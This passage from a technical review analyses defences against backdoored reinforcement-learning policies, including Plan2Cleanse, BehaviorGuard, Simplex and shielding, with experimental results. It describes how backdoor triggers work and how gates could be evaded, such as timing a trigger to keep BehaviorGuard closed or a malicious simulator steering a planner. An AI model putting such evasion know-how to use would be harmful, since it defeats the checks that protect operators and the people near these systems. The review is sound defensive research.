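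Chen and colleagues tested this on four 4×4 trigger patterns, using 1,000 frames for each, about a tenth of which contained the trigger. The correct region won 60 of 64 votes for a checkerboard, 14 of 15 for a solid square, 44 of 62 for an equals sign and 35 of 50 for a cross. When they showed triggers to a clean policy, it produced 18 votes, nine of them for one cell. They concluded that this policy had no consistent trigger because the leading cell had no majority and had won votes on under 1% of all frames.

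That margin is thin, since the solid square, a real trigger, received votes on only 1.4% of frames, against 0.9% for the leading cell in the clean policy. The share of votes separates the two cases better, but the totals are just 15 and 18 votes, so a few frames could change the verdict.

### How often the search finds a trigger

Chen and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the search found at least one valid trigger. They ran each method 500 times with different random seeds, for up to 1,000 episodes per run. Wang and colleagues' training method produced the backdoored policies, ten per environment, with triggers such as bending a particular limb.

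Besides the walking robots, the experiments included a simulated mobile network modelled on O-RAN, an open standard for such networks. The policy decides which base station serves each phone and at what power. The attacker controls one phone and sends the trigger through its signal measurements. Depending on the policy, the trigger activated the backdoor anywhere from rarely to almost every time.

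| Setting | Plan2Cleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Four-legged robot | 94.6% | 58.6% |
| O-RAN, highly responsive backdoor | 93.6% | 1.3% |
| O-RAN, moderately responsive | 90.6% | 2.0% |
| O-RAN, minimally responsive | 73.5% | 1.5% |

Random search did surprisingly well against the four-legged robots. Its 58.6% success rate over 1,000 episodes means about one random sequence in 1,100 passed the test. Chen and colleagues suggest that the robot's limited range of motion makes it easy to find a trigger by chance. The full search found no triggers in clean policies, which supports their explanation over the alternative that the test was too lenient.

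These rates describe an audit before deployment and don't measure how many attacks the gate would catch during play. A run counts as a success if it finds one trigger, even if the policy has others. A defender can raise the chance of finding a trigger by repeating the search. If each run against a minimally responsive backdoor independently had a 73.5% chance of success, three runs would find a trigger about 98% of the time. But some of those backdoors were much harder to find than others, so three runs would succeed less often against the hardest.

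The triggers the search finds resemble the attacker's but don't match them exactly. For humanoids, the average distance from the true trigger was 2.51 for the sequences Plan2Cleanse found and 3.70 for ordinary movements. For four-legged robots, the distances were 1.88 and 2.38. The gate's dangerous regions surround the found sequences, so a smaller gap between the two distances makes it harder to include the true trigger while excluding ordinary movements.

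The search also took few simulated steps, averaging 46 per trigger for humanoids and 384 for four-legged robots. The humanoid figure is doubtful because 46 steps amount to fewer than five full sequences, too few for the scores to guide the search much, and random search almost never succeeded in 1,000 episodes. The average may divide the steps needed to find one trigger among the many similar triggers near it.

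### Choosing the replacement action

When the gate opens, Plan2Cleanse copies the current state into the simulator and tries different actions for the policy's robot. It simulates 500 short futures, or rollouts, for the walking robots. The first rollout follows the policy exactly. In the others, the program adds random noise to the policy's action for the first three steps, drawing a separate value for each joint from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1. The policy then acts without noise for the remaining step or two. The program picks the rollout with the highest total discounted reward and executes its first action in the real game.

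With continuous actions, this search hardly branches, although Chen and colleagues call it a tree search. Two random draws almost never produce the same action, so each rollout follows its own path from the first step. In effect, the planner tries 500 small variations on what the policy was about to do and keeps the best.

The policy's own action is always among the candidates. If the gate opens on a false alarm, the planner can keep that action, and it switches only when another one scores higher in simulation. A fixed default action is worse in this respect because it replaces the policy's choice on every false alarm. However, the planner's guarantee covers only the few simulated steps, and the highest score may be partly due to luck. If 500 equally good actions had random errors in their estimated returns, the highest estimate would exceed the true value by about three standard deviations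 of the error on average.

The simulated robot also runs on the backdoored policy. If the backdoor is active, every rollout follows the failing policy with a little noise added, and the planner picks the variation that fails least over the next few steps. Replanning at each step can improve on this over time, as long as the gate stays open.

The noise limits how far an override can move from the failing action. The chance that a draw shifts two particular joints by more than 0.2 each in the right directions is about one in 1,900, and the planner makes only 500 draws. Humanoids did better with noise that stays similar from one step to the next, while independent noise worked best for four-legged robots. A sustained push in one direction may correct a humanoid's balance more effectively than a series of unrelated pushes.

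The simulated opponent follows a default policy, whatever the real opponent is doing. If the real opponent is halfway through a trigger, the rollouts simulate a return to normal play. The backdoor may then never activate in simulation, so the policy's next action looks safe.

Overriding an action also does not hide the trigger from the policy. Chen and colleagues describe an early override as preventing the backdoor from activating, but the policy still observes every move the opponent makes. If the policy remembers the trigger, like the one Wang and colleagues trained, the gate can stop overriding actions while the backdoor is still active. Patch triggers don't cause this problem when the policy has no memory, because the backdoor stops as soon as the patch disappears.

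### Performance with the defence switched on

All scores below are for policies facing a trigger. Chen and colleagues ended each Pong episode at the first point, so a score of 1 means the agent won every point and 0 means it won half. The trigger appeared on a quarter of Pong frames and a fifth of Breakout frames.

| Game | Undefended | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Run to Goal, win rate | 34.7% | 53.3% |
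| Pong, 3×3 patch | −0.067 | 0.993 |
| Pong, 4×4 patch | 0.033 | 0.950 |
| Pong, 5×5 patch | −0.093 | 0.753 |
| Breakout, score | 16.25 | 20.50 |

In Pong, the defended agent won nearly every point when the trigger was the smallest patch and about 88% when it was the largest. The defended score also varied with the patch's shape, from 0.787 for a cross to 0.973 for an equals sign among 4×4 patterns. In Breakout, the defence recovered almost two-thirds of the difference between the undefended score and the 22.93 scored without a trigger.

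The defense raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the 47.0% of a clean humanoid. Removing a backdoor cannot by itself make a robot better than one that never had a backdoor, so some of the increase may be extra skill from the planner. Chen and colleagues say that replanning also stabilizes the robot, which is plausible because a planner with an accurate simulator should improve almost any imperfect policy. Giving a clean humanoid the same planner on the same steps would show how much of the increase is extra skill, but they do not report that test.

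The four-legged robot won 31.3% of its games with Plan2Cleanse, less than with PolicyCleanse, a defence based on fine-tuning. This is between the win rates of Wang and colleagues' triggered and normal four-legged robots, although Wang and colleagues used different backdoors. Chen and colleagues think these triggers are harder to counter because their effects are subtler and spread over more of the movement.

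In the mobile network, a clean policy averaged 12.1 gigabytes per second. With Plan2Cleanse, the backdoored policy stayed above 11.5 for moderately and minimally responsive backdoors. The result for minimally responsive backdoors is weaker evidence of how well the replacement actions work, because the defence replans only when it detects a trigger and those backdoors rarely activate.

### The cost of an override

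Each override of a walking robot takes about 2,000 simulated steps, from 500 rollouts of four steps each. A backdoor that kept the gate open for 50 steps would require 100,000 simulated steps. For the mobile network, each override needs about 50 simulated steps and took an average of 26.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. Chen and colleagues compare this with a control loop that allows between 10 milliseconds and one second per decision. The planner is fast enough for most of that range, but too slow for the shortest time limits.

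No timing is reported for the walking robots. At the network simulator's rate of roughly half a millisecond per step, 2,000 steps would take about a second, far too long for a robot that is losing its balance. Simulating a humanoid may be faster or slower. The rollouts are independent, so a defender with enough hardware could run all 500 at once and wait only as long as four or five steps take.

Some of these budgets are uncertain because the text of the paper and its parameter table disagree:

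| Environment | Rollouts × steps, text | Rollouts × steps, parameter table |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | 500 × 4 | 500 × 5 |
| O-RAN | 50 × 1 | 10 × 5 |
| Pong | 50 × 20 | 30 × 20 |
| Breakout | 30 × 20 | 50 × 20 |

The O-RAN totals are the same either way, and the others stay within a factor of two. The difference matters more for interpretation, because looking one step ahead in a network is much simpler than looking five steps ahead.

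### Triggers the search does not find

If the search misses a trigger, the gate has no dangerous region for it, and the policy runs with no defence against that trigger. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tree search cannot cover every sequence and may miss rare triggers. They argue that it is still more likely than random search to find triggers, because it uses lost reward to guide it towards harmful moves.

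This guidance works only if a partial or approximate trigger already lowers the policy's reward. With a backdoor written as an if-statement, it may not, and PolicyCleanse, which also relies on drops in reward, failed on such backdoors. Plan2Cleanse would probably have the same problem, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on backdoors stored in a network's weights.

Strong ordinary signals can also mask a trigger. In the mobile network, triggers were hardest to find when phones were close to a base station, because their strong connections hid the effect of the attack. Chen and colleagues' remedy for hard cases is to rerun the search from other seeds and starting states, which requires more simulation but no extra access to the policy.

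### A simulator that is wrong or malicious

Both stages depend on the simulator. Chen and colleagues argue that moderate simulator errors matter little, because the planner looks only a few steps ahead and has to rank the candidates correctly, not predict their exact returns. For example, a simulated floor that is slightly too slippery affects all 500 rollouts in a similar way. But they planned and tested in the same simulated environments, so their results do not show how well the method works when the simulator differs from the real world.

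Deliberate simulator errors are more dangerous than random ones. Rathbun and colleagues' malicious simulator leaves the physics intact and changes only which actions it executes around triggered states. If the agent chooses the attacker's action, the simulator secretly executes a sensible one instead, and if the agent chooses any other action, it executes a random one.

Rathbun and colleagues designed this to train a backdoor into a policy, but a similar simulator could also mislead a planner. Suppose the trigger is meant to make a car accelerate into a crossing. In the rollouts, braking would lead to a string of random movements and a poor return, while accelerating would appear to go well. The planner would then make the real car accelerate. Tests of the simulator's accuracy in ordinary driving would not expose the problem.

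A learned world model used for planning can itself be backdoored. In *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm's success rate fell from 78% to about 11% when a red patch appeared.

### Harm that the reward does not show

The offline search looks for drops in reward, so it can miss a backdoor that causes harm without lowering reward, such as the one in *PNAct* that makes driving unsafe.

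Replanning for reward could increase the danger. In one driving task from *PNAct* (Guo et al.), a clean agent trained only for reward earned 31.9, with a safety cost of 65.8. A clean agent also trained to limit the cost earned 19.2, with a cost of 20.1. A planner that picks the highest-reward action may push a cautious policy towards driving like the first agent, whether a real trigger or a false alarm opened the gate.

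Chen and colleagues respond that defenders can score the search on any outcome they consider harmful, as the humanoid test does with falls. For the driving task, that would mean adding the safety cost to the score. However, defenders have to name the harms in advance, and an attacker can choose one they left out.

Some attackers lower the victim's reward without aiming to. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025), an attacker receives the most reward for steering the victim to a yellow flag, not for minimizing the victim's reward. The victim's return still fell to −1.40 when the trigger was active, partly because the route passed close to traps that each carried a 10-point penalty. A search for triggers that lower the victim's reward might find this backdoor, but only because the traps were near the route.

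### Looking four or five steps ahead

Plan2Cleanse looks four or five steps ahead when choosing a walking robot's action, which is short compared with the time these backdoors take to do visible damage. Accumulated reward takes about 40 steps to show that a robot has been triggered, so the search in Guo and colleagues' *PolicyCleanse* waits 50 steps before judging the result.

Plan2Cleanse may work with such a short horizon because its task differs from that of PolicyCleanse. PolicyCleanse has to detect whether a robot is failing, when rewards also vary from game to game for ordinary reasons. Plan2Cleanse compares actions from the same posture against the same simulated opponent, so a small difference in reward can be enough to rank them. For humanoids, Chen and colleagues found that the gain in win rate levelled off once the planner looked at least four steps ahead.

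A planner with a short horizon can still choose the wrong action. If a long stride earns reward for moving forward but makes the robot fall 15 steps later, a five-step rollout includes that reward but not the fall. The Atari planner has less of this problem because it looks 20 steps ahead, roughly the time between two hits of the ball in Breakout.

Short rollouts also need frequent rewards. Chen and colleagues repeated their offline search with only an end-of-game reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it still found triggers in nearly every run. They did not repeat the replanning test with that reward. Unless the game was about to end, all 500 five-step rollouts would score zero, and the planner would have no basis for choosing among them.

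## Replacing the action with a recorded one or a backup controller's

Plan2Cleanse needs a fast, trustworthy simulator every time it overrides an action. A defender without one can prepare the replacement in advance. BehaviorGuard (Yu et al.) replays actions recorded during normal operation. In an older solution, control engineers hand the machine to a simple backup controller that they have already proved safe.

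### Scoring the action probabilities

BehaviorGuard reads the probability that the policy gives to each available action. From clean runs, the defender computes the average probability $\mu_k$ of each action $k$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The drift score at step $t$ is

$$\text{BDS}_t=\tfrac12\left(z_1^2+z_2^2+\dots+z_K^2\right),\qquad z_k=(p_{t,k}-\mu_k)\,/\,(\sigma_k+\epsilon)$$

where $K$ is the number of actions, $p_{t,k}$ is the current probability of action $k$, and $z_k$ is its distance from the average in standard deviations. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a Pong policy moves the paddle up with an average probability of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If a trigger raises that probability to 1, this action alone adds about 6 to the score.

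The averages cover all clean steps, regardless of what was on the screen, so the score also rises when a clean policy has good reason to be unusually certain, such as when the ball is about to pass the paddle. Yu and colleagues set the threshold $\tau_D$ at the 95th percentile of clean scores, so 5% of clean steps exceed it.

They also use the scores to judge whether a policy contains a backdoor. For each run, they combine the average score with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean operation, and they flag the run if the total exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs. The AUROC was above 0.90 in all four Atari games they tested.

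This test needs a baseline from a policy known to be clean, because a backdoored policy would look normal compared with its own trigger-free runs. The gate, however, works best with a baseline from trigger-free runs of the policy it protects, because ordinary differences between two policies would otherwise raise the scores. Yu and colleagues assume that a buyer can get a baseline from a limited number of trial runs or from old logs, but they do not discuss which policy should produce it.

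### Five flagged steps in a row

The gate opens only when each of the last $L$ steps has scored above the threshold:

$$g_t=\begin{cases}1, & \text{BDS}_i>\tau_D\ \text{ for all } i=t-L+1,\dots,t\\ 0, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

While the gate is open, BehaviorGuard executes a recorded action with probability $p$ and the policy's own action otherwise. The defaults are $L=5$ and $p=0.5$.

Suppose an attack lasts 20 steps and every step scores above the threshold. The gate opens on the fifth step, so the first four malicious actions get through. BehaviorGuard replaces about half of the other 16, so the agent executes about 12 of the attacker's 20 actions in total. About 16% of the time, the agent would still execute seven malicious actions in a row, which can be enough to lose an Atari game.

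In return, the window reduces false alarms. If each clean step had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, five in a row would open the gate on only one clean step in 3.2 million, because $0.05^5\approx3\times10^{-7}$. But neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, so high scores tend to cluster. If a high-scoring clean step had an 80% chance of being followed by another, the gate would be open on $0.05\times0.8^4\approx2\%$ of clean steps. That is well below the 5% for a gate with no window, but about 65,000 times the independent estimate. At that rate, BehaviorGuard would override about 1% of clean steps. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the gate opens in clean play.

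The Atari experiments varied both settings. Values of $p$ between 0.25 and 0.5 clearly improved on no replacement, while higher values added little and risked unnecessary overrides. Intermediate values of the window length $L$ worked best, because short windows led to premature overrides and long ones let the attack continue.

An attacker who controls an instant trigger could exploit the window by repeatedly showing the patch for four steps and removing it for one. The gate would stay closed as long as the step without the patch scored below the threshold, so the policy would take the attacker's action on 80% of steps with no overrides. Yu and colleagues tested larger patches and a trigger that moves around the corners of the screen, but not one timed to keep the gate closed.

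### An action chosen by the clock

For each time step, the defender records the most common action in clean runs. If the gate opens at step 300, BehaviorGuard plays the action recorded for step 300, regardless of where the ball is. If a game runs longer than the recording, BehaviorGuard restarts the recording from the beginning. The lookup is quick because it never compares states, and the whole defence adds only about 18% to the policy's running time.

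The table shows average scores for the Atari games and win rates for the walking-robot games, over 1,000 episodes each:

| Game | No trigger, undefended | No trigger, defended | Trigger, undefended | Trigger, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 465.2 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 775.1 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 1,672.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
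| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 51.0% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo (humanoid) | 33.0% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 49.4% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

BehaviorGuard barely lowers performance when there is no trigger and recovers nearly all of the lost performance when there is one. But in Space Invaders, a 5×5 patch trigger still lowered the defended policy's score to 651.8, about 10% below the score without a trigger.

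The Breakout result is stranger because the defended agent scored 517.8, when a defence that only cancelled the trigger would bring the score back to about 445. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Individual scores vary by about 120 points, so an average over 1,000 games is uncertain by only about four. The choice of threshold also explains little of the gap, since 517.8 matches a run with the threshold at the 97th percentile, and a run at the 95th scored 508.9.

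Yu and colleagues attribute recovery above the clean level to "regularization effects" and do not investigate further. The recorded actions themselves are unlikely to be the cause. Replaying the usual actions could reproduce a good game if every game started identically and involved no randomness. But BehaviorGuard leaves half the actions to the policy even when the gate is open, so the game soon departs from the recording, and the right paddle movement depends on where the ball is now.

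The overrides may help simply because they differ from the actions the agent would have taken. An occasional different action stops the attacker's action from repeating, and it may also free the agent from an unproductive habit, such as returning the ball along a path that no longer hits any bricks. If so, a random action might work as well as a recorded one. Shuffling the recording would test this, but Yu and colleagues don't report doing so.

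The score also suggests that the trigger was present for only part of each game. If a permanent trigger kept the gate open, the agent would take the attacker's action on half of its steps and a clock-driven action on the other half. The competent policy would never be in control, so the agent could hardly outscore a clean one. The paper does not state how often the trigger appeared, so readers cannot tell from the table how BehaviorGuard would perform under a persistent attack.

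### Several agents and continuous actions

In games with several agents, other players' behaviour changes a policy's action probabilities even without a trigger. Drift scores were also more tightly clustered for a backdoored humanoid in Sumo than for a clean one, but more spread out for backdoored Atari agents. Yu and colleagues therefore add a measure of how abruptly the rarity of the score changes from one step to the next. In You Shall Not Pass, removing this measure lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.84 and the win rate with the defence from 50.2% to 34.0%.

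BehaviorGuard overrides only the victim's actions in competitive games, but it may override the whole team's in cooperative ones, because a single compromised agent can ruin everyone's coordination. For the team, it combines the agents' counts of high-scoring steps into one number and opens the gate when that number reaches $L$. Yu and colleagues do not specify how to combine the counts, but an average would never open the gate for one compromised agent among normal teammates. No agent's count can exceed $L$, so the average would reach $L$ only if every agent had looked abnormal on every step in the window.

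It is also unclear how BehaviorGuard works on the walking robots. The drift score is computed from the probability of each action in a list, but a robot's actions are continuous, since each joint can receive any amount of force within a range. The supplement only repeats the formula for discrete actions, and the paper's conclusion lists continuous actions as future work, even though the results include three walking-robot games. A defender protecting a robot would have to work out the missing step, perhaps by dividing each joint's range into intervals.

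Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BehaviorGuard depends on its clean baseline and may need recalibrating when the policy is updated or meets new opponents. They have not tested it against attackers who train a backdoor to keep the drift score low.

### Handing control to a verified backup

BehaviorGuard checks whether the policy looks abnormal, while the Simplex architecture checks whether the machine is about to enter a state it cannot safely get out of. Control engineers developed Simplex to make safe use of software they could not verify. It pairs a high-performance main controller with a simple backup that engineers have proved safe. A decision module passes on the main controller's commands until one would take the machine into a state the backup cannot handle.

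*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes the Boeing 777's two flight controllers. The normal controller runs complex software written for that aircraft, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers had understood for decades. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the older laws can stabilize it. Sha argues that nobody needs to know whether an individual command is correct, as long as the resulting state is one of these.

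The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set $\mathcal R$ for which

$$s\in\mathcal R\ \Rightarrow\ f(s,\beta(s))\in\mathcal R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal R\cap\mathcal U=\varnothing$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\beta(s)$ is the backup's action, and $\mathcal U$ is the set of unsafe states. A backup that takes over inside the region $\mathcal R$ never leaves it and so never reaches an unsafe state. The gate therefore opens when the main controller proposes an action $a$ for which $f(s,a)\notin\mathcal R$.

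Phan and colleagues tested a backup controller on a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles. The backup starts by braking as hard as it can. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. It must also stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, plus a centimetre to allow for gaps between its sensors. At full speed, the backup must therefore take over before the nearest obstacle is closer than 0.41 metres, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

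### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup kept control until a person re-enabled the main controller. With a backdoored policy as the main controller, an attacker could use one trigger to disable it until someone re-enabled it. Neural Simplex returns control automatically, but the condition for returning it is stricter than the condition for taking it away. The rover's policy regains control once every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The stricter condition adds 0.4 metres, the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed, so the backup can't take over again for at least four steps.

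The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. In those runs, it controlled the rover for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds. It stopped the rover, turned it in a random safe direction and drove on, without heading for the target. The backup is proven to avoid collisions, but not to make progress toward the target. Neural Simplex also retrains the policy while the backup is driving, which goes beyond a test-time intervention, but the switching does not depend on it.

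For an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes, Phan and colleagues used a backup that turns the pump off. The backup cannot remove insulin the patient has already received, so it has to take over while blood sugar is still in the safe range. The policy regains control if a simulation of the next 10 steps predicts no further takeover.

This simulation has the same weakness as Plan2Cleanse's rollouts. If it does not include the trigger, a backdoored policy behaves well in it and regains control, and the attacker can trigger the policy again. The gate still blocks every dangerous dose, but control may keep passing back and forth. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

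### Finding the recoverable region

The guarantee depends on how well the defender estimates the recoverable region. For a pendulum that must stay upright, Nesti and colleagues used standard stability theory, which gives a region certain to lie inside the true one. They note that another common method, computing every state the system could reach, can be too slow for real-time use and scales poorly to complex systems. Either method would be difficult to apply to a humanoid with 17 joints, and its engineers would first need a simple backup controller that they could prove keeps it standing.

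If the estimated region is too small, the system stays safe but the backup takes over needlessly. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) reduces these takeovers by extending the region while the system runs. When the main controller proposes an action that leads outside the known region, the backup takes over, and the program tries to prove that the backup would also have kept the system safe from the state that action would have reached. If the proof succeeds, the program adds that state to the region and allows the action next time. A backdoored policy cannot use this procedure to add unsafe states, because the proof concerns only the backup.

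*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes applying Simplex to much larger models, in controllers where a foundation model helps with perception and planning. The backup only has to keep the system safe, not match the main controller's abilities. For example, a robot that follows spoken instructions could have a backup that just stops it.

### Shielding

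Shielding constructs a similar gate for systems that a finite model can describe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the environment as an opponent that may choose any outcome the model allows, and compute the states from which the system can obey the rule whatever the opponent does. These states correspond to the recoverable region. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in this set.

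One example is a shield for a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, the outflow is between zero and one, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill it to the brim. A detector triggered only by overflow would respond too late to prevent it.

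A shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the action after the policy has chosen. A buyer can add the second kind to a finished policy without retraining it or accessing its weights. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy rank its actions and the shield execute the highest-ranked safe one. This keeps the executed actions close to those a clean policy would have chosen on its own. But if a backdoor is active, the compromised policy produces the whole ranking, and the highest-ranked safe action may still serve the attacker.

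When outcomes are random, forbidding all risk may leave no action to choose from. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that computes each action's risk, the probability of an eventual violation if all later actions are as safe as possible. If an action's risk exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the shield replaces it with one from a fallback rule the user supplies, such as braking.

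That definition is too optimistic for a backdoored policy, whose later actions may be as risky as the shield permits. With $\delta=0.01$, a policy that took a 1% risk on every step would cause a violation within 100 steps about 63% of the time. A threshold of zero avoids this problem, and Pranger and Könighofer use one in a grid game where an adversary tries to catch the agent. Their tool must list every state of the model individually, which limits it to small problems.

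Building the model is often the hardest part. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano et al., 2022) describes a shield that learns one from the agent's own experience and blocks actions that resemble earlier mistakes. The shield permits actions it has no evidence about so that the agent can keep exploring. This makes it poorly suited to backdoors, because the first triggered failure may take the system into a state it has never visited.

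### Safety without a trigger detector

A Simplex gate or a shield with a threshold of zero does not need to detect a trigger. Its proof covers every action the policy might propose, so it applies equally to a backdoor in the weights, a backdoor written as an if-statement, and an ordinary error. Most of PolicyGuard's flags are false because attacks are rare, but that rarity is not a problem for the gate or shield, since overriding a clean policy that is about to hit a wall is still the right decision.

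Checking an action's consequences also catches attacks that leave the reward intact, such as the unsafe driving in *PNAct*. A shield with a rule against entering hazards would block that attack even if the trigger were unknown.

In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) used Simplex to defend against deliberate attacks, after the Stuxnet worm had driven industrial motors outside their normal speeds. They put the backup controller and the decision module on separate hardware, so the physical system stays safe even if malware takes over the main computer. Because checks of the physical state detect attacks late, they also monitored the control program's running time, and could detect changes as small as 0.6 microseconds. This timing check would probably not reveal a backdoor in a network's weights, since the network does the same arithmetic with or without the trigger.

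These guarantees depend on the gate receiving the machine's true state. A patch on a camera image may change the policy's action without affecting a backup that uses separate distance sensors. But if both rely on the same corrupted sensor, the gate may calculate that the rover is a metre from a wall when the rover is about to hit it.

The safety rule also has to cover the harm the attacker intends. When Wang and colleagues triggered the humanoid's backdoor in Run to Goal, most games ended in ties, which would not violate a rule against falling. Maderbacher and colleagues partly address such cases by supporting rules that require progress, such as reaching a given state within a set time. A defender could use such a rule to require the humanoid to cross the line before the game ends, although no backup could guarantee that against a capable opponent.

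Attacks on the choice of goal are harder to block. A shield that limited force and speed would still let a robot arm under the GoBA attack pick up the wrong object. To prevent this, the shield would need to identify the object the user asked for from the instruction and the camera image, which is the same task the policy performs.

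## Repairing the observation before the policy sees it

An override leaves the trigger in the policy's observations, so a policy with memory can stay triggered. Repairing the observation avoids this if the repair comes early enough, because the policy never receives the trigger. The policy also still chooses every action, so the defender needs no planner, recorded actions or backup controller. But the repair has to remove the trigger without removing anything the policy needs.

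### Projecting onto the directions clean states occupy

Bharti and colleagues treat each observation as a list of $D$ numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel on a screen. In clean observations, some combinations of these numbers vary a lot and others hardly at all. For example, a corner pixel that is black in every clean frame does not vary, so anything else there is suspect. The defence keeps the combinations that vary in clean observations and discards the rest.

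Before deployment, the defender runs the policy in a clean environment for $n$ episodes and keeps one observation from each. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, then gives $D$ perpendicular directions $u_1,\dots,u_D$, in order of how much the clean observations vary along them. The variance along direction $i$ is $\lambda_i$. The first $d$ directions span the safe subspace. At run time, the defence replaces each observation $o$ with its projection onto that subspace,

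$$Po=\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_i\,(u_i^{\top}o)$$

and the unchanged policy acts on $Po$. If a trigger $f$ lies entirely in the discarded directions, then $Pf=0$. The policy therefore receives $P(s+f)=Ps$, exactly what it would have received without the trigger.

### A bound on the lost return

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the repaired policy can lose, even against an attacker who chooses each trigger after seeing the whole history of states. If $V^*$ is the best achievable return and $V$ is the repaired policy's return under attack, then with high probability

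$$V^*-V\;\le\;\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\lambda_{d+1}+\dots+\lambda_D}\;+\;\varepsilon$$

The first term is the approximation error from the clean variation the projection discards. The second, $\varepsilon$, comes from estimating the subspace with a finite number of observations.

The proof assumes that the policy is smooth, meaning that when an observation changes by some distance, the action probabilities change by at most $L$ times that distance, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. It also assumes that the attacker adds triggers only in the discarded directions and that the triggered observations have a bounded average size. Clean observations must stay within a fixed distance of the safe subspace and rarely take extreme values.

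Suppose $L=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and the discarded variance totals 0.000001. Its square root is 0.001 and $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, so the approximation error is 10. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is 100. The policy is therefore guaranteed to lose at most a tenth of that, plus $\varepsilon$. If the discarded variance were 0.0001, the error term would be 100 and the bound would guarantee nothing, because no policy can lose more than 100.

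In a closed loop, a wrong action can reduce future return by up to 100, and the policy can make one at any of the about 100 steps in its effective horizon, which together give the factor of 10,000. The approximation error is also present without an attack, because the projection discards the same variation from clean observations.

The number of clean observations needed grows with $dD/\big((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\big)$. For Breakout, $D$ is 28,224 and $d$, the number of directions Bharti and colleagues keep, is about 20,000. If every other constant in the formula were 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 10 would require about $6\times10^{14}$ observations, but they used 32,768. The theorem explains why projection can work, but it does not guarantee their Breakout result.

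A backdoor written as an if-statement breaks the smoothness assumption. The estimated subspace is never exact, so a small part of the trigger remains after the projection. A smooth policy hardly reacts to it, but an if-statement that checks for it could still run the failing policy.

### Boxing and Breakout

Bharti and colleagues tested the projection on two Atari games. In Boxing, the policy reads 32 bytes of the game's memory instead of the screen, and the trigger sets a byte that is always zero in clean play to 255. The triggered agent walks up to its opponent and lets itself be beaten. In Breakout, the trigger is a 6×6 square of pixels near the top left of the playing area, and the triggered agent stops moving.

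With enough clean observations, the repaired policy scored about as well under attack as the original did without a trigger. Boxing needed about two dozen, while Breakout needed tens of thousands. Each score is an average over only 20 episodes. Both triggers are also ideal for the method, because they occupy parts of the observation that never change in clean play.

The defender has to choose $d$, the number of directions to keep. The score falls if $d$ is too small, because the policy loses information it uses, or too large, because that lets the trigger through. Bharti and colleagues kept only the directions before the first steep drop in variance, which were 24 of the 32 in Boxing.

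Vyas and colleagues reproduced the Breakout result, but their missing-brick trigger survived the projection. The pixels that make up the gap also vary in clean play, so the safe subspace includes them. A projection also cannot remove a trigger such as an opponent standing still, because each individual observation of a stationary opponent is ordinary.

### How much of the trigger lies outside

*ORAN-DEFEND* applies the same projection to a controller in a mobile network and measures how its success depends on the trigger. The controller observes eight measurements of a phone's connection, such as bitrate, error rate and signal strength, over the last 20 time steps. That makes 160 numbers, and the defence keeps 20 directions. If $\Delta$ is the change the trigger makes to an observation, the share of it outside the safe subspace is

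$$\eta=\frac{\lVert\Delta-P\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When $\eta=1$, the projection removes the whole trigger. The paper calls $\eta$ an energy fraction, but the formula is a ratio of lengths, so a value near 1 can leave more of the trigger than it suggests. At $\eta=0.985$, $\sqrt{1-0.985^2}\approx17\%$ of the trigger's length remains inside the subspace.

In the main tests, $\eta$ is 1 by construction, because the attacker starts with a disturbance that makes the connection look worse and keeps only the part that lies in the discarded directions. The backdoored policies are trained and tested with this same trimmed trigger. Each of four attack methods lowered the controller's return from about 0.17, in the worst case to −4.7, and the projection recovered all of the loss in every case.

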